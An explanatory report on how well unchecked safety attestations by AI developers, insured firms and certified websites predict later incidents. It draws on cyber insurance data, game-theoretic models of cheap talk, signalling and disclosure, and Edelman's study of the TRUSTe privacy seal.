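# How well self-attested safety practices predict AI incidents

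## What a safety attestation is and what it would mean for it to predict incidents

A safety attestation is an organisation's formal statement that it follows a named safety practice. Nobody checks the statement before other people rely on it. AI developers make attestations in published safety policies and in documents they produce under new laws. Companies that use AI make them to their customers. Firms applying for cyber insurance, which covers losses from events such as hacking and data theft, make them by ticking boxes on a form. Attestations are cheap and quick to collect, whereas a regulator or insurer could not inspect every organisation in person.

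Whether attestations predict incidents is a separate question. In March 2024 the US government released a standard form on which companies selling it software attested to secure development practices. It dropped the requirement in January 2026. According to Inside Government Contracts' *OMB Rescinds the Common Form Secure Software Attestation Requirement* (2026), the budget director, Russell Vought, called the process "unproven and burdensome". In principle, anyone could test whether it is unproven by comparing a list of who attested to what with a list of who later had an incident, meaning an event in which a system causes harm or suffers a breach.

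### Attestations, certificates, audits and measurements

Standards bodies use "attestation" more widely than this report does. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary for this kind of checking, uses it for any formal statement that something has met specified requirements. It calls the statement a declaration if the organisation under assessment issues it, and a certification if an independent body does. In this report, "attestation" always means an unchecked declaration. Many people would call that "self-certification", but Electropedia, an online vocabulary for electrical engineering, marks that term as deprecated because readers confuse it with a certificate from an outside body.

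An audit is a process in which someone gathers information about an organisation and judges objectively how far it meets the requirements. Organisations can audit themselves, and under the ISO/IEC definitions an audit by an outside consultant still counts as the organisation's own if the organisation controls the consultant. "Audited" therefore means little unless one knows who did the audit and what they saw. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines AI audits more strictly, as those in which a third party with deep access to non-public information verifies a developer's safety claims and evaluates its practices. It grades such audits on four levels. At the lower levels, auditors still rely heavily on what the company tells them, and only at the highest could they rule out serious deception. Brundage and colleagues judge the top two levels not yet feasible,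 so for now even a good AI audit is likely to rely partly on the developer's own attestations.

An outside measurement doesn't rely on what the organisation says about itself. Cyber insurers, for instance, can use outside scans, which are automated checks of a firm's internet-facing systems. A scan can be wrong, and it detects little beyond those systems.

In December 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published a framework under SB 53, a California law that requires large AI developers to describe how they handle catastrophic risks. It was the first major AI company to do so, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). The framework is an example of a safety attestation because in it Anthropic describes its own practices, including how it evaluates its models for dangerous capabilities and how it protects them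 from theft.

Zendesk, for example, deploys AI in the customer-service software it sells. It submitted a self-assessment of its AI controls (specific protective measures) to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body that keeps a public registry of such assessments. It also submitted a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI. The self-assessment is an attestation, since the Cloud Security Alliance's *Demonstrate Trusted AI Security with STAR for AI* describes that tier of the scheme as coming "without a third-party audit". The certificate comes from an outside party, but it establishes only that Zendesk has a management system for AI, not that its AI is safe.

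Insurance applications contain the most clear-cut attestations. Travelers' *Multi-Factor Authentication Supplement* (2023) covers one control, requiring users to prove their identity in two different ways, such as with a password and a code sent to a phone. The applicant ticks yes or no for email, for remote access to the network, and for administrators' access to backups, servers and other equipment. A senior executive signs that the answers are true "to the best of his or her knowledge and belief" and, except in North Carolina, that the insurer may rely on them. A longer Travelers application has similar boxes for firewalls, anti-virus software and the installation of critical patches within 30 days.

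### Why the best evidence comes from cyber insurance

Those ticked boxes matter because the insurer can compare them with the firm's later losses. It keeps the questionnaire and any claim (a request for payment) the firm files after an incident, and it has these records for thousands of firms. There are far too few developers of the most capable AI models to supply similar data.

The cyber insurance market is big enough for this to be useful. American insurers had 4,368,614 cyber policies in force in 2024 and received nearly 50,000 claims, according to Business Insurance's *Cyber insurance premiums fall in U.S. for first time, up globally*. Those figures come from the *Report on the Cybersecurity Insurance Market* (2025) by the NAIC, the association of US state insurance regulators, which routinely collects claim counts and premiums from insurers. NetDiligence's *Annual Cyber Claims Study*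 (2025) breaks down 10,402 claims by cause and type of data involved.

This evidence has several limits, however. Data linking a firm's security weaknesses to its chance of an incident remain limited "even today", according to the American Academy of Actuaries' *Cyber Data* (2026). Insurers record different things in different ways, and old computer systems make it costly for them to add new categories. Attackers also look for new weaknesses when a firm fixes old ones, so an answer that predicted claims well three years ago may no longer do so. Claims are also an imperfect measure of incidents. A firm without business interruption cover can lose a week's trade to a cyberattack and have no valid claim for the loss.

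Cyber insurance also differs from AI in what firms attest to and who bears the loss. A cyber questionnaire mostly covers a firm's defences against intruders, and much of the loss falls on the firm. An AI developer's attestation is largely about what its own product will do, often to people who have no contract with the developer. The insurance record is good evidence of how reliable unchecked answers are when they have consequences, but much weaker evidence of how large any effect would be for AI.

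### Truth, prediction and cause

Suppose a firm states that it requires multi-factor authentication for all remote access. This raises three questions. The first is whether the statement is true, which an inspector with access to the network could find out. The second is whether firms that make the statement have fewer incidents than firms that don't, which can be answered from records on many firms without inspecting any of them. The third is whether multi-factor authentication prevents incidents, which requires something close to an experiment, comparing firms that are alike in every other way. People often confuse these questions, but they can have different answers.

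A true statement can be useless as a prediction because it is about the wrong thing. *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) examined sites that displayed the privacy seal of a company called TRUSTe, whose rules did not limit how much email a site could send. A test address given to one certified site, Maxmoolah.com, received 485 emails a week. This did not require the site to lie, because its privacy policy allowed it to share users' addresses.

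A statement can also predict incidents even if the practice it describes does nothing to prevent them. Suppose multi-factor authentication were worthless. Firms that had it would still tend to have competent IT departments that also tested backups and installed patches, so they would have fewer claims. An insurer could use the answer to set prices without caring why it worked. But a regulator who made the practice compulsory because of this correlation would not reduce incidents, since requiring it doesn't give a badly run firm a competent IT department. Even a false answer can be informative, since a firm that says yes but has forgotten about one old server may well be safer than a firm that says no.

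An effective practice can also look ineffective. If the firms that are attacked most heavily adopt the most protection, a practice could halve their incidents and still leave them with more than other firms. So neither a weak nor a strong correlation between attestations and incidents proves whether the practices work.

### When a yes should raise confidence

Prediction is the easiest question to find numbers for, and it needs two measures. Relative risk is the incident rate in one group divided by the rate in another. If 6% of the firms answering no have an incident in a year, against 3% of those answering yes, the relative risk for the no group is 2. The likelihood ratio is the share of safe firms that give an answer divided by the share of unsafe firms that give the same answer. "Safe" here means having a low underlying chance of an incident, which the person reading the form can't see.

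Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, connects the answer to the hidden fact. Write P(safe | yes) for the probability that a firm is safe given that it answered yes. Then:

P(safe | yes) = P(yes | safe) × P(safe) ÷ [P(yes | safe) × P(safe) + P(yes | unsafe) × P(unsafe)]

The answer raises confidence only if the left-hand side is greater than P(safe), the probability before anyone read the form. Dividing through by P(safe) and rearranging leaves this condition:

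P(yes | safe) > P(yes | safe) × P(safe) + P(yes | unsafe) × P(unsafe)

The right-hand side is the share of all firms that answer yes, which is a weighted average of the safe firms' rate and the unsafe firms' rate. The safe firms' rate exceeds that average only if it exceeds the unsafe firms' rate, which means the likelihood ratio must be above 1. Edelman derives the same condition for website seals, which should reassure a visitor only if trustworthy sites get them more often than untrustworthy ones do.

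In a hypothetical group of 1,000 firms, 800 are safe and each have a 2% chance of an incident per year, while 200 are unsafe and each have a 10% chance. Of the safe firms, 95% answer yes when asked about a particular safeguard, as do 80% of the unsafe firms.

| Answer | Safe firms | Unsafe firms | Share safe | Expected incidents a year | Incident rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 760 | 160 | 82.6% | 31.2 | 3.4% |
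| No | 40 | 40 | 50% | 4.8 | 6.0% |
| All firms | 800 | 200 | 80% | 36 | 3.6% |

A yes has a likelihood ratio of 0.95 ÷ 0.80, or about 1.19, so it raises the probability that a firm is safe only from 80% to about 83%. A no is rare but much more informative. Unsafe firms are four times as likely as safe ones to answer no, so a no raises the probability that the firm is unsafe from 20% to 50%. Firms that answer no have about 1.8 times the incident risk of firms that answer yes, although unsafe firms are five times as risky as safe ones. Of the 36 expected incidents, 31 happen at firms that answered yes, so an incident at a firm that attested to good practice does not by itself show that the question was worthless.

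The rates are invented but plausible. The national figures for 2024 imply roughly one claim per hundred policies. Insurance Journal (2026) reported that the insurer Chubb had about 10 claims per hundred cyber policies among its large accounts in 2025, down from about 15 the year before. The higher rate among large companies is presumably due at least partly to greater exposure, or opportunity for incidents, since they have more systems, more staff and more worth stealing. A comparison of claim rates that ignores exposure can easily end up measuring company size.

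The example also shows why small samples are inadequate. Only 80 firms answer no, and they have about five incidents a year between them. If their true rate were the same 3.4% as everyone else's, chance alone would produce five or more incidents in about one year in seven. An analyst with a single year of data from 1,000 firms therefore could not confidently tell whether answers to the question predict incidents.

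Now suppose the insurer starts refusing cover to firms that answer no, and every firm answers yes. The likelihood ratio becomes 1 ÷ 1. The probability that a firm is safe, given its yes, is 80%, the same as before it answered. The expected incident rate among firms that answer yes is the overall 3.6%, and there is no longer a group that answered no to compare it with. Economists call this pooling. Safe and unsafe firms give the same answer, so the insurer can't use it to tell them apart, even though the firms differ as much as before.

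A yes can even become very weak evidence that a firm is unsafe. Suppose the 40 unsafe firms switch to yes while the 40 safe ones, being scrupulous, still admit that they lack the safeguard. Then 760 of the 960 firms answering yes are safe, or 79%, compared with 80% of all firms.

Something like this happened with the TRUSTe seal, and the effect was larger. TRUSTe relied mainly on applicants' assessments of themselves, so its seal was close to a self-attestation. Edelman compared it with the results of SiteAdvisor, a service whose automated systems signed up for websites' email and installed their downloads to see what followed. (He sat on its advisory board.) Of 924 certified sites, 50 (5.4%) proved untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of 528,457 uncertified sites. These counts give certified sites a relative risk of about 2.2 and the seal a likelihood ratio of about 0.45. A visitor who knew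 nothing else about a site should have trusted it less for having the seal. The competing BBBOnLine privacy seal, whose issuer examined applicants in more detail, has a likelihood ratio of about 2.4, which makes it evidence that a site was trustworthy. But only three of its 287 certified sites were untrustworthy, and a handful more would have erased the difference.

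## When an unchecked statement can carry information

The TRUSTe and BBBOnLine seals made similar promises, but TRUSTe's was a bad sign and BBBOnLine's was probably a good one. How informative an unchecked statement is depends largely on what a dishonest speaker would lose by making it. Economists have modeled this since the 1970s. In their models, one player, here usually an AI developer, knows something the other doesn't and makes a statement about it. The other player, such as a regulator, hears the statement and makes a decision that affects them both. Each does what is best for itself and knows that the other will too. An equilibrium is a pair of strategies that neither player would want to change, given the other's strategy.

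### Free talk when everyone wants approval

Cheap talk means statements that take no money or effort to make, that nobody can check and that carry no penalty if false. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) gives the example of an employer and a job applicant whose ability may be high or low. The table below keeps the paper's payoffs but replaces the applicant with a developer, whose system is safe or unsafe, and the employer with a regulator. Each cell lists the developer's payoff first and the regulator's second.

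| | Regulator approves | Regulator rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Safe developer | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Unsafe developer | 2, 0 | 1, 3 |

The developer speaks first, and then the regulator decides. If the regulator thinks the system is safe with probability q, approval is worth q to it and rejection is worth 3(1 − q), so it approves when q is above 3/4.

Suppose the regulator takes developers at their word. A safe developer says "safe" and gets 2. An unsafe developer gets 1 if it admits the truth and 2 if it says "safe", so it also says "safe". The regulator can work out that both types say the same thing, which is called pooling, so hearing "safe" does not change q. If 80% of developers are safe, the regulator approves them all, including the unsafe ones. If only half are safe, it rejects them all, including the safe ones, who have no way to stand out. Stronger wording doesn't help, because an unsafe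 developer can copy that too. Wolitzky (2024) gives the general result in *Lecture 4* of an MIT course. If the speaker wants the listener to say yes whatever the truth is, no equilibrium is informative.

The trouble comes from the payoffs, though, and talk can be free and still honest. Change one number in the table, so that an unsafe developer gets 0 from approval instead of 2, perhaps because it would have to pay for the damage its system caused. It now prefers rejection. Both types tell the truth and the regulator can believe them. (The regulator could also ignore everything developers say, in which case they might as well talk nonsense. This is technically an equilibrium too, but Farrell and Rabin consider it absurd among people who share a language.)

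Most attestations look more like the original table. An applicant for cyber insurance wants cheap cover whether or not its backups work. Taken literally, the model implies, probably too strongly, that insurers learn nothing from a questionnaire unless a false answer would hurt the applicant. Farrell and Rabin themselves remark that people seem to lie less, and doubt each other less, than game theory suggests they should.

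### Partly shared interests

Many conflicts of interest are milder than this. A developer may want somewhat more freedom than a regulator would grant, without wanting to release something that would ruin the company. Crawford and Sobel (1982) showed in *Strategic Information Transmission* that unchecked statements can be truthful in such cases, provided they are vague.

In the standard example, a system's safety is a number t between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Only the developer knows t. The developer sends a message, and the regulator then chooses a, the amount of freedom to allow. The regulator wants a to equal t, and its loss is (a − t)². The developer wants a to equal t + b, where b is the developer's bias, and its loss is (a − t − b)².

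Precise statements can't survive here. With a bias of 0.1, a developer at 0.3 whom the regulator believed would claim to be at 0.4. The regulator would learn to subtract 0.1, the developer would add more, and so on. But suppose there are only two messages, "low" and "high", with developers below some cut-off x saying "low" and the rest saying "high". The regulator responds to each message with the average of the developers who send it, which is x/2 for "low" and (1 + x)/2 for "high". A developer exactly at the cut-off must be indifferent between the two, so its favourite outcome, x + b, has to lie halfway between them:

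x + b = ½ × [x/2 + (1 + x)/2] = ¼ + x/2

x = ½ − 2b

The cut-off must be above 0, so this works only if b is below 1/4. With b = 0.1, the cut-off is 0.3, and the regulator allows 0.15 after "low" and 0.65 after "high". A developer at 0.2 would ideally like 0.3. It would exaggerate slightly if it could, but it can only say "low" or "high". Truthfully saying "low" gets it 0.15 less than it wants, while saying "high" gets it 0.35 more than it wants, so it does better by telling the truth.

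That single word is worth a surprising amount. It cuts the regulator's average squared error by 63%, compared with hearing nothing. At a bias of 0.2 only the worst tenth of developers say "low", and the error falls by 27%. At 1/4 and above, talk conveys nothing. Smaller biases allow finer distinctions, with up to seven messages at b = 0.01. Each band of developers is 4b wider than the one below it, so the messages are always vaguest about the safest developers. Sobel and Crawford proved that equilibria take this banded form under much more general assumptions. (Part of their proof was wrong, but Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"*, repaired it and the theorem stands.)

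The result depends on developers disliking too much freedom. That is plausible for a company choosing how widely to release a model that could bankrupt it. It is much less plausible if the listener decides only whether to approve or how large a discount to give, because every developer wants the largest discount it can get. An insurer could therefore get more honest answers from the same form by using it to decide what help a client needs than by using it to set the price.

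A speaker who always wants a yes can still be informative by comparing two things. Wolitzky gives the example of a seller with two goods and a buyer who will take at most one. The seller doesn't care which good sells, so it has no reason to lie about which is better. When the seller says which is better, the buyer's chance of buying rises from 1/2 to 2/3. By the same logic, a firm might honestly tell an insurer which of its defences was weakest while claiming that all of them were excellent. But if the seller makes slightly more money on one of the goods, that difference may determine which one it calls better.

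### Signals that cost the unsafe more

Another way to be believed is to do something expensive. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) describes workers who produce either 1 or 2 units of value. Employers can see each worker's education but not their productivity. Getting y units of education costs a less productive worker y and a more productive worker y/2. Employers pay 2 to anyone with at least y* units of education and 1 to everyone else.

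Less productive workers who get the education end up with 2 − y*, so they skip it if y* is above 1. More productive workers end up with 2 − y*/2, which beats the 1 they would get without it if y* is below 2. Any requirement between 1 and 2 therefore separates the groups perfectly, even if the education teaches nobody anything. This assumes that the signal costs less productive workers more. If it cost everyone the same, both groups would make the same choice and employers would learn nothing from it.

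On this account, many safety attestations are poor signals even when they are expensive. An unsafe firm can sign a form as easily as a safe one. A long safety framework costs money to write, but the cost depends mainly on whether the company has policy staff, so the document is better evidence of the company's size than of its safety. Paying outside specialists to attack a system is a more promising signal, because a careful developer may pass the first time, whereas a careless one has to fix what the specialists find and pay for another round.

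Signalling can also be wasteful. If half the workers in Spence's example are of each type and nobody signals, everyone earns the average of 1.5. With a requirement of y* = 1.5, the more productive workers are left with 1.25 and the less productive with 1, so both groups are worse off than they would be without signalling. That calculation leaves out any benefit from matching people to the right job, which is why a regulator would want the information.

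### Claims that a developer can prove

So far, developers have been free to say anything. Now suppose they can say nothing or be vague, but cannot lie, because a false statement would soon be discovered and they would have to make good on it. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) uses the example of a seller who knows how many apples, from 0 to 100, are in a closed box.

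If the seller says nothing, the buyer might guess that the box holds about 50 apples. But a seller with more than 50 would have said so, so a silent seller must have 50 or fewer. That lowers the buyer's guess to about 25, but a seller with more than 25 would also have spoken up. The argument repeats until the buyer concludes that a silent seller has no apples at all. By the same reasoning, a seller who says "at least six" must have exactly six. Sellers anticipate this and reveal the true number, even when it is embarrassing. Economists call this unraveling. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) reaches the same result for a salesman who can withhold data but not falsify it.

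Nobody opens the box before the sale, so the seller's claim about the number of apples is unchecked in the sense this report uses. It is still completely informative, because the buyer can count the apples later. Checking must be possible and have consequences, but it doesn't have to happen before the sale.

Unraveling also depends on several other conditions that often don't hold for AI safety. One is that proof costs almost nothing, and Grossman notes that the theorem fails otherwise. Suppose developers' safety scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and each developer gains in proportion to the score listeners think it has. If proving a score costs the equivalent of 10 points, developers below 20 stay silent. Listeners then assume that a silent developer has the group's average score of 10, which is what a developer at 20 would have left after paying for proof.

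The listener must also know that the developer has the information. If half of developers never ran the test, silence could mean either a bad result or no result. With the same even spread of scores and free proof, developers with results below about 41 stay silent and pass for ones that didn't test. This is a serious problem for new kinds of AI risk, where an outsider may not know which tests a company has run. It also gives companies a reason to keep secret which tests they have run.

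Milgrom also considers a variant of his model in which the buyer can take in only a few of the available facts, and the salesman reports the most favourable ones. A developer whose results on 20 safety tests are scattered evenly between 0 and 100 can truthfully publish three that average about 90. To correct for this, a reader must know that there were 20 tests, and can then assume that the other 17 scored no higher than the lowest of the three.

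Finally, the listener has to know what to ask. Grossman gives the example of a house, which can have so many possible defects that a buyer doesn't know which to ask about. He warns that a law requiring sellers to disclose everything relevant may not solve this, because sellers who fear lawsuits will disclose so much that the disclosures no longer reveal much about quality.

Grossman suggests a warranty where quality is hard to prove but failure is easy to see. The hypothetical firms from the previous section have a 2% yearly chance of an incident if safe and 10% if unsafe, so a promise to pay $10 million after an incident costs a safe firm $200,000 a year on average and an unsafe one $1 million. In Grossman's model, every seller offers a full warranty because buyers treat anything less as a sign of low quality, and a buyer with full cover no longer needs to know how good the product is. He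 was surprised that warranties weren't more common, pointing out that he could buy theft insurance but not from the company that sold burglar alarms. An AI developer's warranty to its customers would do little for other people harmed by its system.

### When lying is costly but possible

Most real attestations fall between cheap talk and provable claims, because a firm can lie but runs some risk in doing so. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) models this by adding to Crawford and Sobel's game a penalty that rises with the square of the lie's size. The paper mentions random audits, the work of falsifying evidence, and a dislike of lying among the possible sources of this penalty. A parameter k scales the penalty, and at k = 0 the game is cheap talk again.

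In the equilibrium Kartik studies, almost all developers exaggerate. Those low on the scale exaggerate to different levels, so the regulator can infer the truth from each claim. Those higher up all claim to be perfect. This is unavoidable because each developer has to exaggerate to stay ahead of those below, and no claim can go above the top of the scale.

For instance, suppose the bias is 0.5, twice the level at which cheap talk becomes useless, and k = 1. In the solution to Kartik's equations, a developer whose true safety is 0.1 claims about 0.35, and one at 0.2 claims about 0.53. Everyone above roughly 0.39 claims 1. The regulator knows how much to discount these claims, so its average squared error is 78% lower than if it had heard nothing. That is a bigger improvement than honest but vague talk achieved at a bias of 0.1. The exaggeration benefits nobody, but any developer that stopped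 would be worse off. If one at 0.2 claimed 0.2, the regulator would discount that too and think it less safe than it is.

The penalty for lying, k, must be large enough relative to the speaker's bias for a statement to carry information. In this example, statements convey nothing if the bias is at least k + 1/4, so with a bias of 0.5, a penalty of 0.25 or less is too small. As k grows large, claims approach the truth.

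Kartik's model is a reasonable description of safety claims in general. In this model, a statement can be inflated and still be worth reading, and weak claims deserve more attention than strong ones because they distinguish between developers. Yes-or-no questions on insurance forms would lose some of this information. A firm that would have claimed 0.35 on a scale has to answer yes or no, and if it answers yes, it looks the same as firms that would have claimed the maximum.

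### How large a penalty has to be

For a yes-or-no attestation the arithmetic is simpler. Let G be what an unsafe firm gains if others believe it is safe, p the probability that someone detects the lie, and F the penalty it then pays. If it tells the truth it gains nothing. If it lies it gains G and expects to pay p × F. It therefore tells the truth if

p × F > G, or equivalently F > G ÷ p

If a false attestation wins a contract worth $10 million in profit and there is a 5% chance of detection, the penalty must exceed $200 million to make lying unprofitable on average. If firms that get caught also forfeit the $10 million, the further penalty must still exceed $190 million.

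A 5% chance of detection is plausible. If an insurer or regulator checks a firm's old answers only after an incident, and then only half the time, an unsafe firm with a 10% chance of an incident has a 5% chance of being caught. Random audits would raise that chance and so reduce the penalty needed to deter lying. They may be the only option for small firms. A company with $50 million to lose can't pay a $200 million penalty, so deterring it from a lie that gains it $10 million requires a detection rate above 20%, however severe the law is.

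Penalties can also hit the innocent. Suppose a safe firm that attests has a probability r of wrongly receiving the penalty. It will attest only if G is greater than r × F. For safe firms to say yes and unsafe firms to say no, the penalty has to fall in a range:

G ÷ p < F < G ÷ r

If r is 1%, the penalty must be between $200 million and $1 billion. This is Spence's condition in another form. Signing is free, but it works as a signal because it exposes an unsafe firm to an expected penalty five times as large as a safe firm's. If investigators punish safe and unsafe firms equally often, no penalty of any size will work.

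An attestation can be useful even if some firms lie. Firms differ in how much they gain from lying, so a moderate penalty will deter those with the least to gain. Suppose 80% of firms are safe and all of them answer yes, while half of the unsafe firms also answer yes. A yes then has a likelihood ratio of 1 ÷ 0.5, or 2, and raises the probability that a firm is safe from 80% to 89%. But the firms that still lie are those that gain the most from a yes, and they probably include the firms with the biggest contracts and the most users.

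### Ignorance, mistakes and reputation

All of these models assume that the speaker knows the truth. This is doubtful even for a firm reporting on its own network, and more doubtful for a developer judging whether a new AI model is dangerous. Incentives can't make a firm reveal information it doesn't have. If firms judge their own safety correctly only three times in four, even honest answers have a likelihood ratio of no more than 0.75 ÷ 0.25, or 3.

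Honest mistakes also complicate the case for penalties. A penalty can't deter a firm from giving an answer it sincerely believes, but it can give the firm a reason to check first. Suppose a firm thinks there is a 20% chance that its yes is wrong, and that a wrong answer carries a 5% chance of detection and a $200 million penalty. Its expected loss is 0.2 × 0.05 × $200 million, or $2 million, so it should be willing to spend up to that much to find out. This works only if the penalty applies to mistakes as well as lies. If it applies only to statements the firm knew were false, not checking is cheaper and safer. The signature on the Travelers form, which covers the signer's "knowledge and belief", seems to have this weakness. But punishing every mistake may discourage scrupulous firms from attesting, so that only reckless ones do.

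Most of the models also involve a single encounter, whereas developers deal with the same customers and regulators for years. Spence chose to write about job seekers because they are in the market too rarely to build a reputation for honesty. A 1981 model by Benjamin Klein and Keith Leffler, summarised in *Product Quality with Information Dissemination and Switching Costs* (Rasmusen, 1989), describes a different mechanism for sellers who come back. If they expect to charge more than their costs in the future, they keep quality high now to avoid losing those profits.

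The risk of losing business can deter a firm from lying in the same way as a fine, if the expected loss exceeds the gain from lying. A firm that makes $30 million a year because customers trust it, and that discounts future money at 10% a year, stands to lose business worth $300 million. At a 5% chance of detection, the expected loss is $15 million, which outweighs a $10 million gain from lying. But if the firm is close to bankruptcy, or thinks the next year or two will decide who dominates the market, it might discount the future at 50%. The same business is then worth only $60 million to it, and the expected loss of $3 million is too small to deter it from lying.

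Concern for reputation also deters lying only if customers would leave a developer they caught. They may stay if every rival's statements are equally doubtful or if switching is expensive, and a developer that expects this has little to fear. When a statement concerns a rare catastrophe, years without an incident are weak evidence that it was true, so a careless developer can keep a good reputation for a long time.

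## Who chooses to attest

Many attestations are voluntary, so an organisation decides whether to make one before it decides what to say. That first decision can make a seal misleading even if every member of the seal programme follows all the rules.

Of the 1,000 hypothetical firms from before, 800 are safe, with a 2% yearly chance of an incident, and 200 are unsafe, with a 10% chance. A scheme gives a seal to any firm that writes an incident response plan, and no firm lies about having one. If 20% of the safe firms and 50% of the unsafe ones join, members have an incident rate of 5.1%, compared with 3.1% for non-members. If 50% of the safe firms and 20% of the unsafe ones join under the same rules, and all are still honest, the rate is 2.7% for members and 4.3% for non-members.

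It isn't obvious whether firms that attest will be more or less careful than those that don't. A famous retailer gains little from a seal because customers already trust it, but an unknown website that wants people's email addresses may gain a lot. On the other hand, careful firms tend to write emergency plans.

### Adverse and advantageous selection

Economists use the term adverse selection for cases where riskier parties are more eager to take up an offer. Siegelman (2004) credits the first formal treatment to George Akerlof's 1970 article on used cars. Suppose half of all used cars are worth $10,000 and half $4,000, and only the owners know which. Buyers will pay the average, $7,000. Owners of good cars won't sell at that price, so buyers realise the cars for sale are bad and pay only $4,000.

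Michael Rothschild and Joseph Stiglitz applied the idea to insurance in 1976. In their model, insurers can't tell risky customers from safe ones, but customers know which they are, and the risky ones buy more cover because they expect to need it. Cohen and Siegelman (2010) explain in *Testing for Adverse Selection in Insurance Markets* that this leads to a fairly robust prediction. Among customers who look the same to the insurer, those with more cover should have larger or more frequent losses.

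Advantageous selection is the reverse of adverse selection. *Advantageous Selection in Insurance Markets* (De Meza and Webb, 2001) points out that people who don't mind risk take few precautions and tend not to buy insurance, so the insured can be safer than the uninsured. If firms behave the same way, a voluntary seal could pick out the safer ones even if its rules were useless.

Both kinds of selection can operate in the same market. *Multiple Dimensions of Private Information* (Finkelstein and McGarry, 2006) used a 1995 survey of about 5,000 Americans, average age 78, that asked how likely they were to enter a nursing home in the next five years. Their answers contained information that insurers lacked. Among people whom an insurer would have rated the same, those who put their chances 10 percentage points higher were about 0.4 points more likely to enter a home. They were also about one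 point more likely to have long-term care insurance, which 11% of the sample held. This looks like mild adverse selection.

Yet people with insurance did not enter nursing homes more often than people without it. Finkelstein and McGarry suggest that a second group of buyers cancelled out the first. Wealthier people, and cautious people who wore seat belts and got preventive health care, bought more insurance and needed less care.

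### The positive correlation test

Chiappori and Salanié (2000), in *Testing for Asymmetric Information in Insurance Markets*, turned the Rothschild–Stiglitz prediction into a test that economists have since used in many markets. Take customers who are identical in everything the insurer knows about them, and call that information X. Let c be 1 for a customer who buys the fuller cover and 0 otherwise, and let r be 1 for a customer who makes a claim. The test asks whether this difference is positive:

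P(c = 1 and r = 1 | X) − P(c = 1 | X) × P(r = 1 | X)

If it is, fuller cover and claims go together more often than they would if they were unrelated. Holding X fixed is essential because insurers charge visibly risky drivers high prices, and those drivers may buy less cover because of the price. That choice isn't evidence for or against hidden information.

In practice few customers are identical, so researchers predict each customer's cover and claims from X, then check whether the errors in the two predictions are correlated. The errors were not correlated in French car insurance. *Testing for Asymmetric Information in Insurance with Deep Learning* (Maliar and Salanié, 2024) reanalysed the same data on 6,333 people who had held a licence for a year or less. Of these, 7.6% of those with only the compulsory liability cover claimed for an accident that was their fault, compared with 5.7%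 of those with comprehensive cover. The correlation between cover and claims was close to zero after allowing for factors such as the driver's age, job and region and the type of car. Neural networks, which can detect much more complicated patterns than the original method, found no sizeable group of drivers in which it was positive.

New drivers may be a special case, since they have had little time to learn how well they drive. Cohen and Siegelman find the correlation in some insurance markets and not in others. They argue that this is to be expected, because in some markets customers don't know anything useful that the insurer doesn't, or don't act on it.

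A positive result may mean that risky people buy more cover, or that people with more cover become careless because the insurer will pay, which economists call moral hazard. Even without either effect, people with generous cover claim for small losses that others would pay for themselves, so a test that counts every claim can go wrong. A result of zero is ambiguous too, as the nursing home study shows.

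The same ambiguity affects seals. If certified websites are worse than others, dubious sites may have sought the seal, or decent sites may have started selling visitors' email addresses once visitors trusted them. A visitor can decide whether to trust the site without knowing which happened, but the organisation that runs the scheme needs to know, because tougher entry checks would help with the first problem and later inspections with the second.

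### Do riskier firms buy cyber insurance?

No published study appears to have run the positive correlation test on a cyber insurer's own files, though two come fairly close. The test would require each firm's choice of cover, its later claims, and everything the insurer knew when it set the price, including the questionnaire.

In *Ahead of the Breach*, Oyima-Antseleve (2023) found that large American companies with cyber insurance were more likely to suffer a breach, after controlling for size, debt, industry and an outside rating of their security. Their estimated odds of a breach were about 2.6 times those of uninsured companies, but with only 547 observations, the 95% confidence interval runs from barely above 1 to more than 6. Oyima-Antseleve also inferred who had insurance from the wording of annual reports, and companies that expect trouble are presumably more likely to mention their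 insurance. Even if the result is right, it could reflect either riskier companies choosing to buy insurance or insured companies becoming careless.

The other study, Marsh's *MythBusters* (2026), addresses only what happens after a firm buys cyber insurance. Marsh, an insurance broker, and the University of St. Gallen used more than a decade of records on Marsh clients with revenue below $1 billion. They grouped firms whose risk had followed similar trends, then compared those that bought insurance with those that never did. Buyers had no statistically significant increase in ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a firm's data and demand payment. This is some evidence against moral hazard, although Marsh earns money from selling insurance and doesn't give the number of firms. The study provides almost no evidence about adverse selection, because if riskier firms were more likely to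 buy insurance, matching firms on their earlier risk would have hidden it.

### Edelman's test of website seals

The best direct evidence on who seeks a safety seal is still Edelman's study of TRUSTe and BBBOnLine. It covers roughly the half-million most popular websites, according to a large, unnamed American internet provider. The safety ratings came from SiteAdvisor's automated tests, which checked for spam, spyware, scams, excessive pop-ups and links to other bad sites. The tests used a different email address for every web form so that any junk mail could be traced to its source.

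In the raw comparison, 5.4% of TRUSTe sites were untrustworthy, against 2.5% of other sites. Differences in popularity, or between businesses and charities, might distort these figures, so Edelman controlled for traffic and for whether the address ended in .com or .org. His estimates then imply a rate of about 4.6% for TRUSTe sites, against the same 2.5% for the others.

A more worrying possibility is that certified sites have more features that can fail SiteAdvisor's tests. A static page with no forms or downloads can hardly fail them. When Edelman looked only at sites with web forms or downloads, TRUSTe's were still worse by a statistically significant margin, but his estimates imply that roughly 7% of them were untrustworthy, compared with 5% of the others. So a TRUSTe site was probably about one and a half times as likely to be untrustworthy as a comparable site, rather than more than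 twice as likely, which is still a bad result for a seal meant to reassure people.

BBBOnLine's better result is less certain. If its sites were no different from the rest, chance would produce a result that good about one time in fourteen. Chance is a much less plausible explanation for the gap between the two seals. Edelman writes that BBBOnLine's advantage also holds among the more complex sites. His table has a minus sign there, which would mean the opposite. The minus sign is probably a misprint, because a negative estimate that precise would require about five untrustworthy sites, and BBBOnLine had three.

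### TRUSTe's reply

Edelman first published his results in September 2006, and TRUSTe responded the same day or soon after. TRUSTe (2006) called its process rigorous, saying that on average 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every certified site had to make changes first. These figures show that TRUSTe did some screening, but not that its members were safer than other sites.

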